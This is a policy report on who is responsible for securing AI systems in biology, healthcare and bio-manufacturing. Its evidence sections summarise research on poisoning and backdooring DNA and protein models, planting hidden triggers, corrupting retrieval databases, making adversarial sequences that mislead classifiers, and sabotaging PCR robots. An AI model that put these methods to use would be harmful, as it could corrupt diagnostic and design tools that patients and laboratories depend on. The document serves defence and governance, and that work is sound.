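# Governance gaps in AI-enabled biology: who is responsible for security in biological research, healthcare and bio-manufacturing

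## Biological AI systems and the two kinds of oversight they fall under

Biologists now use artificial intelligence to design proteins, read genomes, plan experiments and run the robots that carry them out. Hospitals use it to interpret patients' genetic data, and drug manufacturers use it to control bioreactors, the tanks in which living cells make a medicine. A biological AI system here means an AI model trained on or used with biological data, together with the datasets, software and machines it depends on. As with other software, attackers can copy it, corrupt it or shut it down for ransom.

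It is hard to say who is responsible for preventing that. Government cybersecurity agencies protect computers and networks. Other agencies and committees control work with organisms and decide which medicines and devices companies may sell. A biological AI system falls under both groups, and each can easily assume that the other is overseeing it.

### One design, from dataset to product

Singh, Lane and colleagues (2025), a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, describe one such system in *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*. They set out to improve a phytase, an enzyme used in animal feed. Plants store most of their phosphate as phytic acid, which most animals cannot digest. Phytases release that phosphate. Most phytases work well only in acid, but acidity varies along an animal's gut, so the team wanted one that stays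 active closer to neutral pH.

The design began with data others had collected. By training on a large database of protein sequences, the protein language model ESM-2 learned which amino acids (the units that make up a protein) tend to occur at which positions, much as a text model learns which words go together. Researchers at Meta released ESM-2 on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and run it. The Illinois team used ESM-2 and EVmutation, a statistical model that compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, to choose 180 altered versions of the phytase to try.

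The team then ordered the phytase gene from one company, Twist Bioscience, and primers from another, IDT. Primers are short pieces of DNA used here to make chosen changes to the gene. At a robotic facility called iBioFAB, scheduling software controlled a central arm that carried plates of samples between instruments. The instruments copied the altered genes, put them into bacteria, extracted the protein and measured how well it worked. Those measurements trained a smaller model, which selected the versions for the next round. In *Self-driving lab*, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's own account, the facility's manager explains that algorithms do the designing and learning while robots do the building and testing. The process covered 448 versions in four rounds over four weeks. The best version was 26 times as active as the natural enzyme at a pH of 6.6, which is slightly acidic.

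Singh and colleagues' work ended with a tested enzyme, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes work that led to a commercial product. The general-purpose model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins without living cells, and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 of them in its cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that users run remotely through software. The cost of making the test protein fell by 40 percent compared with the best earlier result, though people still had to handle reagents and improve protocols. Ginkgo then invited other scientists to order the improved mixture, according to its announcement on the trade site ManufacturingTomorrow. If the product had been a medicine, it would next have gone to a factory, where operational technology (computers that control physical equipment) runs the bioreactors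 and good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding quality rules for making medicines, applies.

Many organisations contributed to a single enzyme at Illinois. Meta supplied one model, and a public web server ran the other. Two companies made the DNA and a third checked its sequence. Thermo Fisher supplied the robot arm and the scheduling software. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo ran a chat window that let someone with no programming skills start a design. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy supported the work. The university ran the laboratory but did not control the security of most of what the laboratory relied on.

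Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, describe AI-enabled biology as a stack of layers (data, models, agents, laboratory automation) and argue that risk comes from the connections among them. An AI agent, a model that can act through tools as well as answer questions, may need only ordinary rules of use if it has no tools connected, but formal controls if it has access to a cloud laboratory or a DNA-ordering account. Holko (2026), in *Toward relational biosecurity*, applies similar reasoning to tampering and argues that manipulation of one component can spread through the others without being visible in any single model. The Illinois results suggest how that could happen. The smaller model's predictions correlated only weakly with the measurements even without tampering, so a batch of bad suggestions would probably not have alarmed anyone.

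### Attack and misuse

An attack on such a system takes one of three forms. In theft, someone copies model weights, unpublished sequences or patient data. In corruption, someone alters training data, measurements or a robot's instructions; altering training data is usually called data poisoning. In a shutdown, someone makes the system unavailable, often for ransom. The operator is a victim in all three cases. In misuse, by contrast, an authorized user asks a system that is working as designed to make something harmful.

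Most writing on AI and biology is about misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, traces misuse from information gathering and design through synthesis and testing to the possible release of a dangerous agent. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), from the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, cites an estimate that only three percent of specialised biological models have safeguards. It discusses safeguards such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or leaving dangerous sequences out of its training data. These would not stop a thief from copying the model's weights or a saboteur from altering them.

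Security risks also depend on whether a model is open. ESM-2 is free to download, so nobody needs to steal it, and the Belfer Center points out that a developer cannot in practice recall a model after releasing it. But a laboratory still has a security problem if it downloads a tampered copy or has trained a private model on secret data.

Attack and misuse can also be stages of the same crime. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, which covers research that could be used to cause harm, warns that an intruder could manipulate a DNA-ordering platform to evade synthesis screening, the checks that DNA makers run on orders and customers. Good screening would help against both that intruder and a dishonest customer. Attacks are the main concern here, and rules against misuse are included where no other rule covers the system.

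### Two communities of oversight

In *Cyberbiosecurity*, Richardson, Connell and colleagues (2019) define cybersecurity as the protection of computer systems from theft and damage, and from disruption or misdirection of the services they provide. This definition applies whatever the computer is used for. US bodies that work on cybersecurity include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards but does not enforce them. In many industries, firms also exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). The people in these bodies know about networks, passwords and intruders, and would apply much the same knowledge at a bank as at a genome centre.

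The life-science bodies start from the organism, the experiment or the product. They include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, the agencies that fund research, and university biosafety committees. Their work covers both biosafety, which guards against accidental exposure or release, and biosecurity, which guards against theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous materials and knowledge. A biosafety committee would ask the Illinois team which bacteria it was using and what genes it was putting into them, but would have no particular reason to ask who could log in to the scheduling software.

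Fans in a high-containment laboratory keep the air pressure lower than in the corridor, so that air leaks inwards and germs do not escape. In a modern building, a networked computer controls these fans. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* lists such controllers among the weak points that governments should address. A network engineer may see just another building controller, like those that run office heating, while a biosafety officer sees a containment barrier and may never have asked whether it is connected to the internet. The framework recommends adding cybersecurity controls to the biosafety and biosecurity procedures that laboratories already follow.

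### The term cyberbiosecurity

This shared ground is called cyberbiosecurity. Murch, So and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a discipline in *Cyberbiosecurity*, and Murch and DiEuliis (2019), in *Mapping the Cyberbiosecurity Enterprise*, credit that article with introducing the term. But the term is slightly older, appearing in the title of a short article by Jean Peccoud and others that Murch, So and colleagues call the first published paper on the subject. Four of that paper's five authors also co-wrote *Cyberbiosecurity*.

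The proposal drew on two lines of work. One was a 2014 study and a series of workshops, involving the FBI, on the security of large biological datasets and the economy growing around them. The other was a security analysis of a working plant that makes trial quantities of protein medicines. The investigators examined the plant's production process, supply chain, computer systems and building as one system.

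Murch and colleagues defined cyberbiosecurity as "understanding the vulnerabilities to unwanted surveillance, intrusions, and malicious and harmful activities" that can occur where the life and medical sciences mix with computers, computer-controlled equipment, supply chains and infrastructure. The definition also includes devising and applying measures to "prevent, protect against, mitigate, investigate and attribute" such threats, for the sake of security, competitiveness and resilience. It is broad enough to cover the theft of trade secrets, which affects competitiveness but need not endanger anyone's health, and the work of identifying who was responsible.

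The authors called this an initial definition and expected others to revise it. Richardson and colleagues did so a year later, emphasizing "malicious destruction, misuse, or exploitation" of valuable information, processes and material. A 2024 review, *Cyber-biological convergence*, still uses the 2018 wording. For practical purposes, cyberbiosecurity is the protection of biological data, processes and materials from harm that arrives through computers. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (2026) describes it similarly, giving hacking and tampering as examples.

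Murch and colleagues wrote that experts in each of the two communities were generally unaware of the other's field. Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-Biosecurity Risk Perceptions in the Biotech Sector*, concluded from a survey that even specialists in biotechnology and cybersecurity did not know cyber-biosecurity well. These findings call for some caution, because the people reporting the divide were mostly trying to found a discipline to bridge it, and two of the researchers behind the survey owned a biosecurity firm. But the complaint persists. *Evaluating laboratory cyberbiosecurity capacity in Morocco*, published in October 2026, repeats that neither cybersecurity nor biosecurity frameworks alone deal adequately with the risks of networked laboratories.

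### How much force a rule has

A definition must be backed by a rule before it obliges anyone to act. The rule needs a duty holder (the person or organisation that must act) and preferably an overseer (the body that checks or enforces the duty). Rules vary considerably in force, and the table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
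| Statute | A legislature | Everyone it covers | The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 |
| Regulation | An agency, using powers from a statute | Everyone it covers | The FDA's GMP rules for medicines |
| Funding condition | A government funder | Only those who accept its money | The National Institutes of Health's rules for recombinant DNA experiments |
| Guidance | An agency | Nobody directly, though it shows what the agency expects | The US health department's 2010 advice to DNA makers on screening orders |
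| Voluntary standard | An industry group or standards body | Those who choose to adopt it | The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's screening standard |
| Company policy | A single company | Its own staff and customers, until the company changes it | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which it assesses biological risks |

A rule's legal rank is only a rough guide to its effect. The reporting act is a statute, but Poireault (2026) reported in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that key details of how it would work were still uncertain in late September 2026, four years after Congress passed it. Further down the table, the Belfer Center finds that most prominent DNA companies comply with voluntary screening standards, so a rule with no legal force already shapes much of the trade. However, a customer who wants to avoid screening can look for a supplier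 that never signed up. A voluntary standard can also become binding later if a regulator or a large customer writes it into a regulation or a contract.

Funding conditions can be strict, but they bind only the laboratories that accept the funding. The Illinois platform had federal support, so its funders could attach security terms to their grants. A company that built an identical platform with private money would not be bound by those terms. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a 2026 review, recommends, among other approaches, a balanced mix of hard law (binding rules), soft law (non-binding rules) and industry-driven measures. The United States already has a mix, and working out who is responsible for a given system usually means finding which parts of it apply.

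### Three kinds of gap

Sometimes no rule applies at all. The Belfer Center gives the example of the benchtop DNA synthesiser, a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering it from a company, and so without regulatory oversight of the sequences. The Center makes a weaker claim about cloud laboratories. It says that no current regulatory framework is adequate for them, but existing rules may still cover part of the problem.

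In other cases a rule applies but nobody enforces it. For example, a funder might require a laboratory to secure its data, then take the laboratory's word that it has done so without checking. As of September 2026, the reporting act was closer to having no rule, because the government had not yet settled the details of the duty and a company could hardly break it until they were settled.

The remaining kind of gap arises when several bodies share responsibility for a matter and none of them leads. The federal government designates 16 critical infrastructure sectors and gives each a sector risk management agency, which leads on its security. Starks (2026) reported in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* that biotechnology does not fit neatly into any of these sectors; it cuts across health, agriculture and industry. As a result, people inside one sector lack the power to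 deal with the whole problem and are less likely to cooperate on it, as Richardson and colleagues described in 2019.

Holko goes further, arguing that a system can comply with the rules at every step and still produce an unsafe result, because each organisation is responsible for its own part and perhaps nobody sees the whole. Her example concerns misuse, in which AI-designed sequences pass a screening system built to recognise known threats, though she grants that demonstrations of this failure are still emerging. Her point about responsibility also applies to attacks. In the Illinois chain, Meta, the DNA companies, Thermo Fisher and the university could each meet every duty they had, and still none of them might be responsible for detecting a file altered on its way from one to the next.

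Different kinds of gap need different remedies. More inspectors would not help with the benchtop synthesiser until there was a rule for them to enforce. A new biotechnology statute could make the confusion worse if it added another agency without establishing which one decides.

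## What can be attacked, and how strong the evidence is

Assigning responsibility for a biological AI system first requires a list of its parts. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* relays advice to map a laboratory's computers and computer-controlled equipment, then work out what would happen if an attacker compromised each one. It names building controls, DNA-ordering platforms, laboratory information management systems (which hold experimental data) and the cloud services that analyse genomes.

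A laboratory can start from published threat models, which set out what an attacker could do to a system and with what effect. The HudsonAlpha Institute for Biotechnology, a genomics institute in Alabama, worked with the University of Alabama in Huntsville to model threats to a real genomics laboratory and published the models, according to the *Program* of CyberBio26, the first international workshop on cyberbiosecurity (San Francisco, May 2026). The team made separate models for security and privacy, which have different priorities.

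The inventory for a biological AI system needs at least the five entries below. The last column is a judgement about who would probably notice theft or corruption. It leaves out shutdowns because staff would notice those at once, whatever they affected.

| What to protect | Harm from an attack | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and reference databases | Theft exposes patients or unpublished work; altered entries cause wrong predictions | A researcher whose results do not fit, perhaps months later |
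| Model weights | A thief can run the model without the owner's limits; altered weights give wrong answers | The owner's security team, or a user who compares the file with the original |
| Model outputs | A clinic misreads a patient's gene, or a laboratory makes the wrong protein | Whoever tests the output in an experiment |
| Laboratory and sequencing machines | Wrong test results, ruined samples | The operator, or whoever runs the next test |
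| Links between the parts, such as file transfers and DNA orders | A correct design arrives as a wrong instruction | The recipient, if they check it against the original |

Some items belong in more than one row. In the Illinois enzyme project, the robots' measurements from each round were also the training data for the next, so altering them would have changed both the record of results and the choice of what to try next.

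### Stolen weights and genomes

Model weights are computer files, so no special demonstration is needed to show that a thief could copy them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that monitoring users, revoking access and screening outputs all depend on the developer still controlling the model. The review is discussing models that developers release on purpose, but the same problem applies to stolen copies. Developers can hide a watermark in the weights to help them recognise unauthorized copies, but a thief can weaken or remove it by modifying the model. An owner who missed the original intrusion might therefore never learn of the theft.

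The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological models whose developers have published only part of the method. If agents can do this well, people could copy a model without stealing its weights, and guarding the weights would do less than it does now to protect developers commercially and prevent misuse.

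Stolen genomic data causes a different kind of harm from a leaked password, because a hospital cannot replace a patient's genome, and the genome also reveals traits that relatives share. Researchers from George Washington University made this argument in a poster at CyberBio26 and proposed that organisations include biological sensitivity when they score the risks of storing genomes in the cloud.

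### Poisoned databases

Many biological models learn from public databases that scientists around the world contribute to. Caswell, Gans and colleagues (2019), researchers at three US national laboratories, called for defending these databases as critical infrastructure. Someone could deliberately submit false entries, and model developers could unknowingly train on them.

Accidental errors give some idea of how deliberately false entries would spread. *Toward a “Poisoner’s Handbook” for Biological Databases* (Dumitras and Pop) describes an error involving *Gemmiger formicilis*, a gut bacterium. Around 2012 or 2013, a major US database began listing its genetic sequence under the wrong group of bacteria. Other databases copied the mistake, and scientists at conferences started remarking on how common that group was in human stool. Curators corrected the entry before it affected published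 results, but one taxonomy website still had the wrong classification in April 2026.

Their other example is *Mycoplasma*, a bacterium that had contaminated samples used for human genome sequences. Many diagnostic tests begin by discarding any DNA that matches the human reference. If the reference contains *Mycoplasma* DNA, a test for *Mycoplasma* may discard the DNA it is meant to detect.

Dumitras and Pop, both at the University of Maryland, say that such threats are not hypothetical. Their cases show that false data can pass through quality control and mislead experts. But those errors were accidental, and an attacker would also need to produce a particular wrong answer without attracting attention. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether databases would detect deliberately modified sequences. They announce initial results on how well biological software withstands corrupted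 data, but the only evidence in their abstract is these accidents. Pop also leads a project with $5.1 million from the National Institutes of Health that aims, among other things, to reduce errors in public databases, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Tackle Data Deluge in Metagenomics*.

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin trained small versions of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, on data they had deliberately poisoned with altered sequences (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Poisoning the Genome*). They aimed to plant a fault that would appear only when the model was given a particular short stretch of DNA. Once altered sequences made up about 1 percent of what the model had been trained on, the fault appeared in 96 percent of the tests designed to trigger it. The poisoned model performed as well as a clean one on ordinary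 DNA, so a developer running the usual checks would not have found the fault.

The group also tested a clinical use. Some changes to BRCA1, a gene that helps prevent cancer, stop it from working, while others are harmless. The researchers trained a classifier to tell them apart, using 3,644 changes sorted in earlier experiments. They then swapped the labels for one region of the gene, so that harmful changes counted as harmless and the reverse. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the classifier's score for that region fell from 0.849 to 0.415, so a doctor relying on it could have wrongly reassured a patient. For a second region, whose labels were unchanged, the score fell only to 0.791.

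To get that result, the researchers had to swap every label in the region, almost half of the whole dataset. When they swapped 40 percent of the region's labels, the score was still about 0.79, so the classifier was fairly robust to moderate tampering. A laboratory that compared even a sample of its labels with the original experiment would probably have spotted the full swap.

In October 2026 the group extended the work to proteins by planting hidden faults in two kinds of protein model (Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues, 2026, *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*). All 24 poisoned models gave the planted output in at least 94 percent of the relevant tests and again behaved almost normally otherwise.

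They also attacked a design system without retraining it. The system looks up existing proteins whose descriptions resemble the user's request and can build pieces of them into its design. The team added a record to the system's database, written to match a request they already knew. The system retrieved that record for 97 percent of requests in everyday language and 58 percent of those in the standard format. When it did, the design changed 62 percent of the time, and about a fifth of the designs acquired the harmless protein segment the team had planted. An attacker would not usually know a request in advance. When the team instead used 1,500 general-purpose records, retrieval dropped to 60 percent for everyday language and 14 percent for the standard format.

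Who can repair the damage depends on the kind of poisoning. The maintainer of the lookup database can delete a bad record, but a model trained on that record keeps the fault in its weights after the deletion. The model's developer or its users then have to remove the fault, and the users may not know it is there.

Neither study established that an outsider could do this to a real model. The researchers controlled the training data, added nothing to any public database and made none of the proteins. Their models were also small, and it is unclear how the attack would scale. If an attacker needs to alter 1 percent of the data, the task grows with the dataset and soon becomes impractical. But the March study cites work on text models in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough, however large the model or its dataset. If biological models are similar, larger datasets will offer little protection.

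### Small changes that mislead a model

An attacker can also alter the sequence a model is given to classify, without changing the model itself. Krishnan, Rangarajan and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Genomic Sequences Could Evade Biosecurity Screening*, presented in 2026, using genomic models that recognise promoters, stretches of DNA that help to switch genes on. They used a program to search for small changes that would mislead the models while keeping the DNA biologically plausible. About 40 to 45 percent of these attacks succeeded.

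The researchers then tried to harden the models by training them on the misleading sequences, labelled with the correct answers. This helped, but after ten rounds 25 to 35 percent of attacks still succeeded, according to the abstract in CyberBio26's programme. Another version of the abstract gives 20 to 30 percent.

It is less clear what counts as fooling the model. Krishnan and Rangarajan report that in an earlier prototype, built in about 48 hours, changing two or three letters out of 300 was often enough to do so. They counted an attack as successful if the model became much less confident, even if its answer stayed the same. They also assumed that the changes did not affect what the DNA does, but acknowledge that they had not proved this. If a change did stop a promoter from working, a model that changed its answer would be correct.

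The experiment does not fully support the title. Recognising promoters is a different task from screening DNA orders for danger, so success at one does not give a success rate for the other. Separate research has found flaws in screening software itself, which raises the question of who should be told about them.

### Robots, sequencers and orders

The most complete demonstration involves a laboratory robot, and the attack did not depend on an AI model. PCR tests, which were used on a huge scale during the COVID-19 pandemic, copy a chosen piece of genetic material until there is enough to detect. Robots can run these tests by following scripts that laboratories download from online repositories. In *PCR Automation Threats and Mitigations* (2026), Naor Dalal and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel found several vulnerabilities in an open-source robot platform and a weakness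 in the standard PCR procedure it was following.

The team combined these into an end-to-end attack that raised the rate of false positives, which could send healthy people into isolation. According to the publication record, the attack could instead raise false negatives, which would let infected people go untreated. The researchers concluded that laboratories need to harden their biological procedures as well as their software, because the procedures were designed to withstand accidents but not sabotage. A cybersecurity team would not normally review the steps of a PCR test.

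The result supports the warning in *The Attack Surface of Wet Lab Automation* (Dalal, Oren and colleagues) that remote control of laboratory robots gives attackers more ways to alter test results or medical products. The team attacked only one platform, so the result does not show how many working laboratories are exposed.

*AEGIS* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for laboratory robots, reports that two common kinds of failure often go unnoticed until a later test fails or someone sees an empty well (a small hollow that holds a sample). Sabotage could be harder to notice, because a saboteur could avoid leaving such an obvious sign. A false positive, for example, looks the same as a true positive from a sick patient, so the first person to suspect a problem might be a doctor whose patient has no symptoms or a public health official puzzled by a sudden rise in cases.

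Laboratories already use negative controls to catch contamination, and these controls can also reveal some attacks. A negative control is a sample known not to contain the target, so a positive result from it means that something has gone wrong. In a poster at CyberBio26, another Ben-Gurion group recommended negative controls as a defence against tampering with orders for PCR primers.

Sequencing machines work in the other direction, turning physical DNA into a computer file. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington encoded malware in synthetic DNA and got it to run through sequencing software, illustrating that a biological sample could carry a computer attack. *Generative biology*, by AlBlooshi, Al Khzaimi and Ahmad, still cites the experiment as evidence of fragility. The experiment is less useful as a guide to present risk, because an intruder would probably find it much easier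 to use a stolen password. *Cyberbiosecurity in Action*, a survey of threats and incidents, describes DNA-encoded exploits as proofs of concept.

Some evidence also suggests that attacks can be detected. In a 90-day trial, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, CISA and others monitored HudsonAlpha's network for suspicious behaviour while genomics research continued. According to CyberBio26's programme, the system raised alerts within minutes in two test scenarios, data theft and tampering with genomic data, and gave no false alarms. The result is encouraging, but the organisation reporting it also ran the trial, and two scenarios show little about which attacks the system would miss. Network monitoring also might not help if a laboratory downloaded a poisoned database in the normal way.

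### Attacks in real use

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed attack on a biological AI model in real use. The example incidents in *Cyberbiosecurity in Action* are ransomware in healthcare and the DNA proofs of concept. Criminals have also attacked drug and device makers, but disrupting a company that uses biological AI is not the same as corrupting the AI.

The nearest event was a July break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports on the alarm that followed, and its headline attributes the hack to OpenAI. Some developers of genomic models publish on Hugging Face, so a breach there could in principle reach laboratories that download from it. The break-in is not evidence that anyone has tampered with a biological model.

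The absence of known cases is only mildly reassuring. The Texas experiments suggest that a poisoned model would pass its usual tests, and a victim who noticed might not have to report it. But attacks may also be rare, because few people would profit from secretly spoiling a protein model, whereas ransomware attackers can make money quickly. Koilakos and colleagues suggest that commercial rivals or governments might have a motive, but give no example.

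The evidence is good enough to justify precautions, but not to estimate how often attacks will happen. Researchers have shown that several components fail under deliberate attack when the attacker has favourable access, but they have not demonstrated a complete attack in which an outsider's false database entry gets past a developer's data cleaning and a laboratory's checks and injures a patient. An organisation with limited money has a stronger case for securing its robots and backing up its data than for buying an elaborate defence against poisoned training data, though recording where the data came from is cheap and still worth doing.

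Much of the wider literature offers less evidence than these experiments do. Tia Pope of North Carolina A&T State University searched for work on cyberbiosecurity and found 59 relevant publications among 1,140 results, according to CyberBio26's programme. About 90 percent were conceptual papers or reviews, which leaves roughly six with original evidence. Chitkushev's *Cyberbiosecurity threats in the time of AI* is a typical conceptual paper. It lists manipulated genomic data and compromised cloud-connected equipment as emerging threats but reports no test of either. Pope's count may understate the experimental work if machine-learning researchers study the same problems under other names. Still, *Evaluating laboratory cyberbiosecurity capacity in Morocco* reaches a similar conclusion, that the field has advanced conceptually but has had little effect on laboratory practice.

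### Deciding what counts

Pope blames part of the problem on cyberbiosecurity's vague boundary. If the field covers everything that involves both computers and biology, researchers cannot say which incidents to count. She proposes limiting it to the protection of systems whose "cyber disruption can produce measurable biological consequences", whatever sector they belong to. Under this definition, a system qualifies if its disruption could have such consequences, even if no harm has occurred yet.

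An altered bioreactor setting is the clearest case. If an intruder changes the temperature, the cells may grow differently or make a faulty medicine, and the manufacturer can measure both effects. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a similar hypothetical scenario in which someone remotely changes the compounds in an automated production system and makes the product useless or harmful. The altered bioreactor setting would qualify under Pope's rule even if staff corrected it in time, and whether or not AI was involved.

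An attack that encrypts a hospital's billing system would normally fall outside the rule. The hospital loses money and time, but its patients are not physically harmed, and an attack does not qualify just because it hits the health sector. It could qualify if the same computers also registered patients and the hospital had to turn ambulances away. Delayed treatment has measurable effects on health, so anyone applying the rule has to decide how indirect a harm can be and still count.

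The stolen protein-design model is the hardest of the three cases to classify. Copying the weights doesn't disrupt the owner's model. The thief might later use the copy to make something harmful, but that harm would not result from disrupting the original. On a strict reading, the theft therefore does not count. The same model could still qualify as a system if it sent designs straight to a robot, because corrupting it would change what the robot made. The broader definition that Murch and colleagues proposed in 2018 would include the theft.

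Pope's rule helps researchers decide which incidents to study together, and it would stop them from counting every hospital ransomware attack as a biological one. But it is too narrow to be the only basis for an organisation's inventory. A company that listed only the systems that meet the rule could leave out a valuable model that has no connection to a laboratory, and then nobody would be responsible for protecting the model's weights.

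## Finding the responsible US cybersecurity agency

An organisation that has listed its systems also needs to know which part of the US federal government deals with their security. This depends mainly on what the organisation supplies. A hospital and a power station may run the same software, but different departments lead on their protection.

### Sectors and their leads

Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001 as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would debilitate security, the economy or public health. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) lists the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and names the sector risk management agency, or sector lead, for each. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads healthcare and public health. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS),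 CISA's parent department, leads eight sectors alone and co-leads two more. CISA does most of DHS's work as sector lead and also coordinates all 16 sectors.

A sector lead is the sector's day-to-day contact in the federal government. Under the memorandum, it must assess the sector's risks every two years, write a plan to reduce them, share threat intelligence and arrange technical help. As national coordinator, CISA studies risks that cross sectors and reviews the leads' proposed requirements for conflicts. If agencies disagree, a council of senior officials tries to reach a consensus and refers what it cannot settle to the National Security Council. This procedure can produce a decision when two agencies both want to handle a biotechnology problem, but it is less useful when each assumes the other is handling it, because then nobody raises a dispute.

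Owners and operators remain primarily responsible for securing their own systems. A hospital must secure its network however well HHS performs as sector lead.

### The directive in force

Many documents still cite Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), which created the current list of sectors in 2013. The 2024 memorandum (NSM-22) replaced it. NSM-22 kept 16 sectors but placed more emphasis on minimum security requirements, on the grounds that voluntary measures had helped but not enough.

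NSM-22 may not last long either. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of it as part of a policy to give state and local governments more responsibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) found no published replacement as of February 2026, and Starks still counted 16 sectors that September. NSM-22 therefore appears to remain in force, but anyone relying on its details should check whether it has been replaced.

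In March 2025 DHS abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a legal framework that had let agencies and companies discuss weaknesses in confidence. DHS proposed a new framework in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). Companies can still meet through their own sector councils, but they may share less if they cannot count on confidentiality.

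### What CISA and HHS can require

CISA has limited power to compel action. It can order federal civilian agencies to fix flaws in their own computers. It can also subpoena an internet provider to identify the owner of a vulnerable infrastructure system, so that it can warn them. The 2022 reporting act directs it to require reports of serious attacks, but the rule for doing so was still unfinished in September 2026. CISA used to enforce anti-terrorism standards at chemical facilities, but that programme expired in July 2023. None of these powers would let it order a private company to encrypt its model weights or disconnect a bioreactor from the internet.

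Most of what CISA provides is optional. Infrastructure operators can decline any of its free services, which have included scans for known flaws, monitoring for intruders, self-assessment tools and visits from regional security advisers.

HHS has two roles. As sector lead, it assesses risks, gives advice and brings organisations together, but it cannot fine a hospital for poor security in that role. It also enforces rules on medicines, medical devices and patient privacy under other statutes. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies with both kinds of role usually keep them separate, so an HHS official who advises a company on security probably doesn't also inspect it. NSM-22 directed sector leads to work with regulators on minimum requirements and, where their powers fell short, to draft a request to Congress for more.

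An agency may also have powers it does not use. The Transportation Security Administration, part of DHS, had authority to regulate pipeline operators but relied on voluntary cooperation for years. It issued binding cybersecurity orders only after a 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast.

The U.S. Code requires the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, to report on the sector leads' effectiveness every four years, and the next report is due by January 2027. In a 2023 review, the audit agency found that only the Environmental Protection Agency, and not HHS, had procedures for tracking its effectiveness as a sector lead. Officials at the lead agencies said that companies' participation was voluntary and that the agencies had little or no money set aside for the job.

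### CISA's staff and budget

CISA's budget also limits how much advice and analysis it can provide. For the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's staff from 3,294 to 2,324 and its funding from $2.87 billion to $2.38 billion. Funding for work with industry and other partners would have fallen from $99.7 million to $37.5 million, and funding for risk analysis from $133.9 million to $36.4 million. These cuts would probably hurt biotechnology more than banking, because biotechnology companies have no obvious lead agency for their sector and so rely more on CISA's cross-sector staff.

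Congress was less willing to cut CISA's budget. In March 2026, the House passed a bill giving the agency $2.6 billion. The Senate's appropriations committee had recommended nearly $2.9 billion, and the two chambers had not agreed on a figure by 10 March. Many staff had already left. According to press reports in spring 2025, departures were expected to reach as much as a third of the workforce.

By October 2026, CISA was rebuilding after staffing cuts and had set a yearlong schedule for reviewing its capabilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Its new strategic plan emphasizes supply chains but mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). That emphasis could still help laboratories that depend on other companies' models and machines.

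### Biotechnology across six sectors

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Critical Biotechnology Infrastructure* identifies six sectors relevant to biotechnology. The examples in the table are judgements based on how the government describes each sector.

| Sector | Sector lead | Biotechnology that might belong |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare and public health | HHS | A hospital laboratory or vaccine maker |
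| Food and agriculture | Department of Agriculture and HHS | A producer of enzymes for animal feed |
| Chemical | DHS | A company that uses microbes to make industrial chemicals |
| Critical manufacturing | DHS | A maker of specialised industrial parts |
| Energy | Department of Energy | A biofuel refinery |
| Defence industrial base | Department of Defense | A laboratory developing materials for the military |

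The commission, which advises Congress, argues that this arrangement leaves biotechnology with no clearly designated protection of its own. It recommends that Congress direct DHS to cover biotechnology within the existing sectors, rather than add a seventeenth, and tell companies which sectors they belong to. The need to tell them suggests that many do not know. The recommendation dates from April 2025 (Livesay, 2025, *National security commission sees opportunity to address cyber needs for biotech*), and two bills introduced in September 2026 take the same approach.

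### How the government designates a sector

Section 9002(b) of the 2021 defence act required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to review the list of sectors. The resulting study, which CISA prepared, found that neither law nor federal policy formally defined a "sector". It also found "a significant gap in formal process, procedure, criteria, and cycle" for choosing sectors and their leads (DHS, 2021). The government had changed the list at least 12 times since 1996. Presidents made some of these changes, but in 2008 the Secretary of Homeland Security added critical manufacturing under an existing directive.

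The study proposed five questions for any new sector:

1. Is it a logical collection of assets, systems or networks?
2. Does it provide a common function to the economy, government or society?
3. Could disruption have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety?
4. Does it face risks that existing arrangements do not fully address?
5. Do the main organisations involved need a partnership beyond those they already have?

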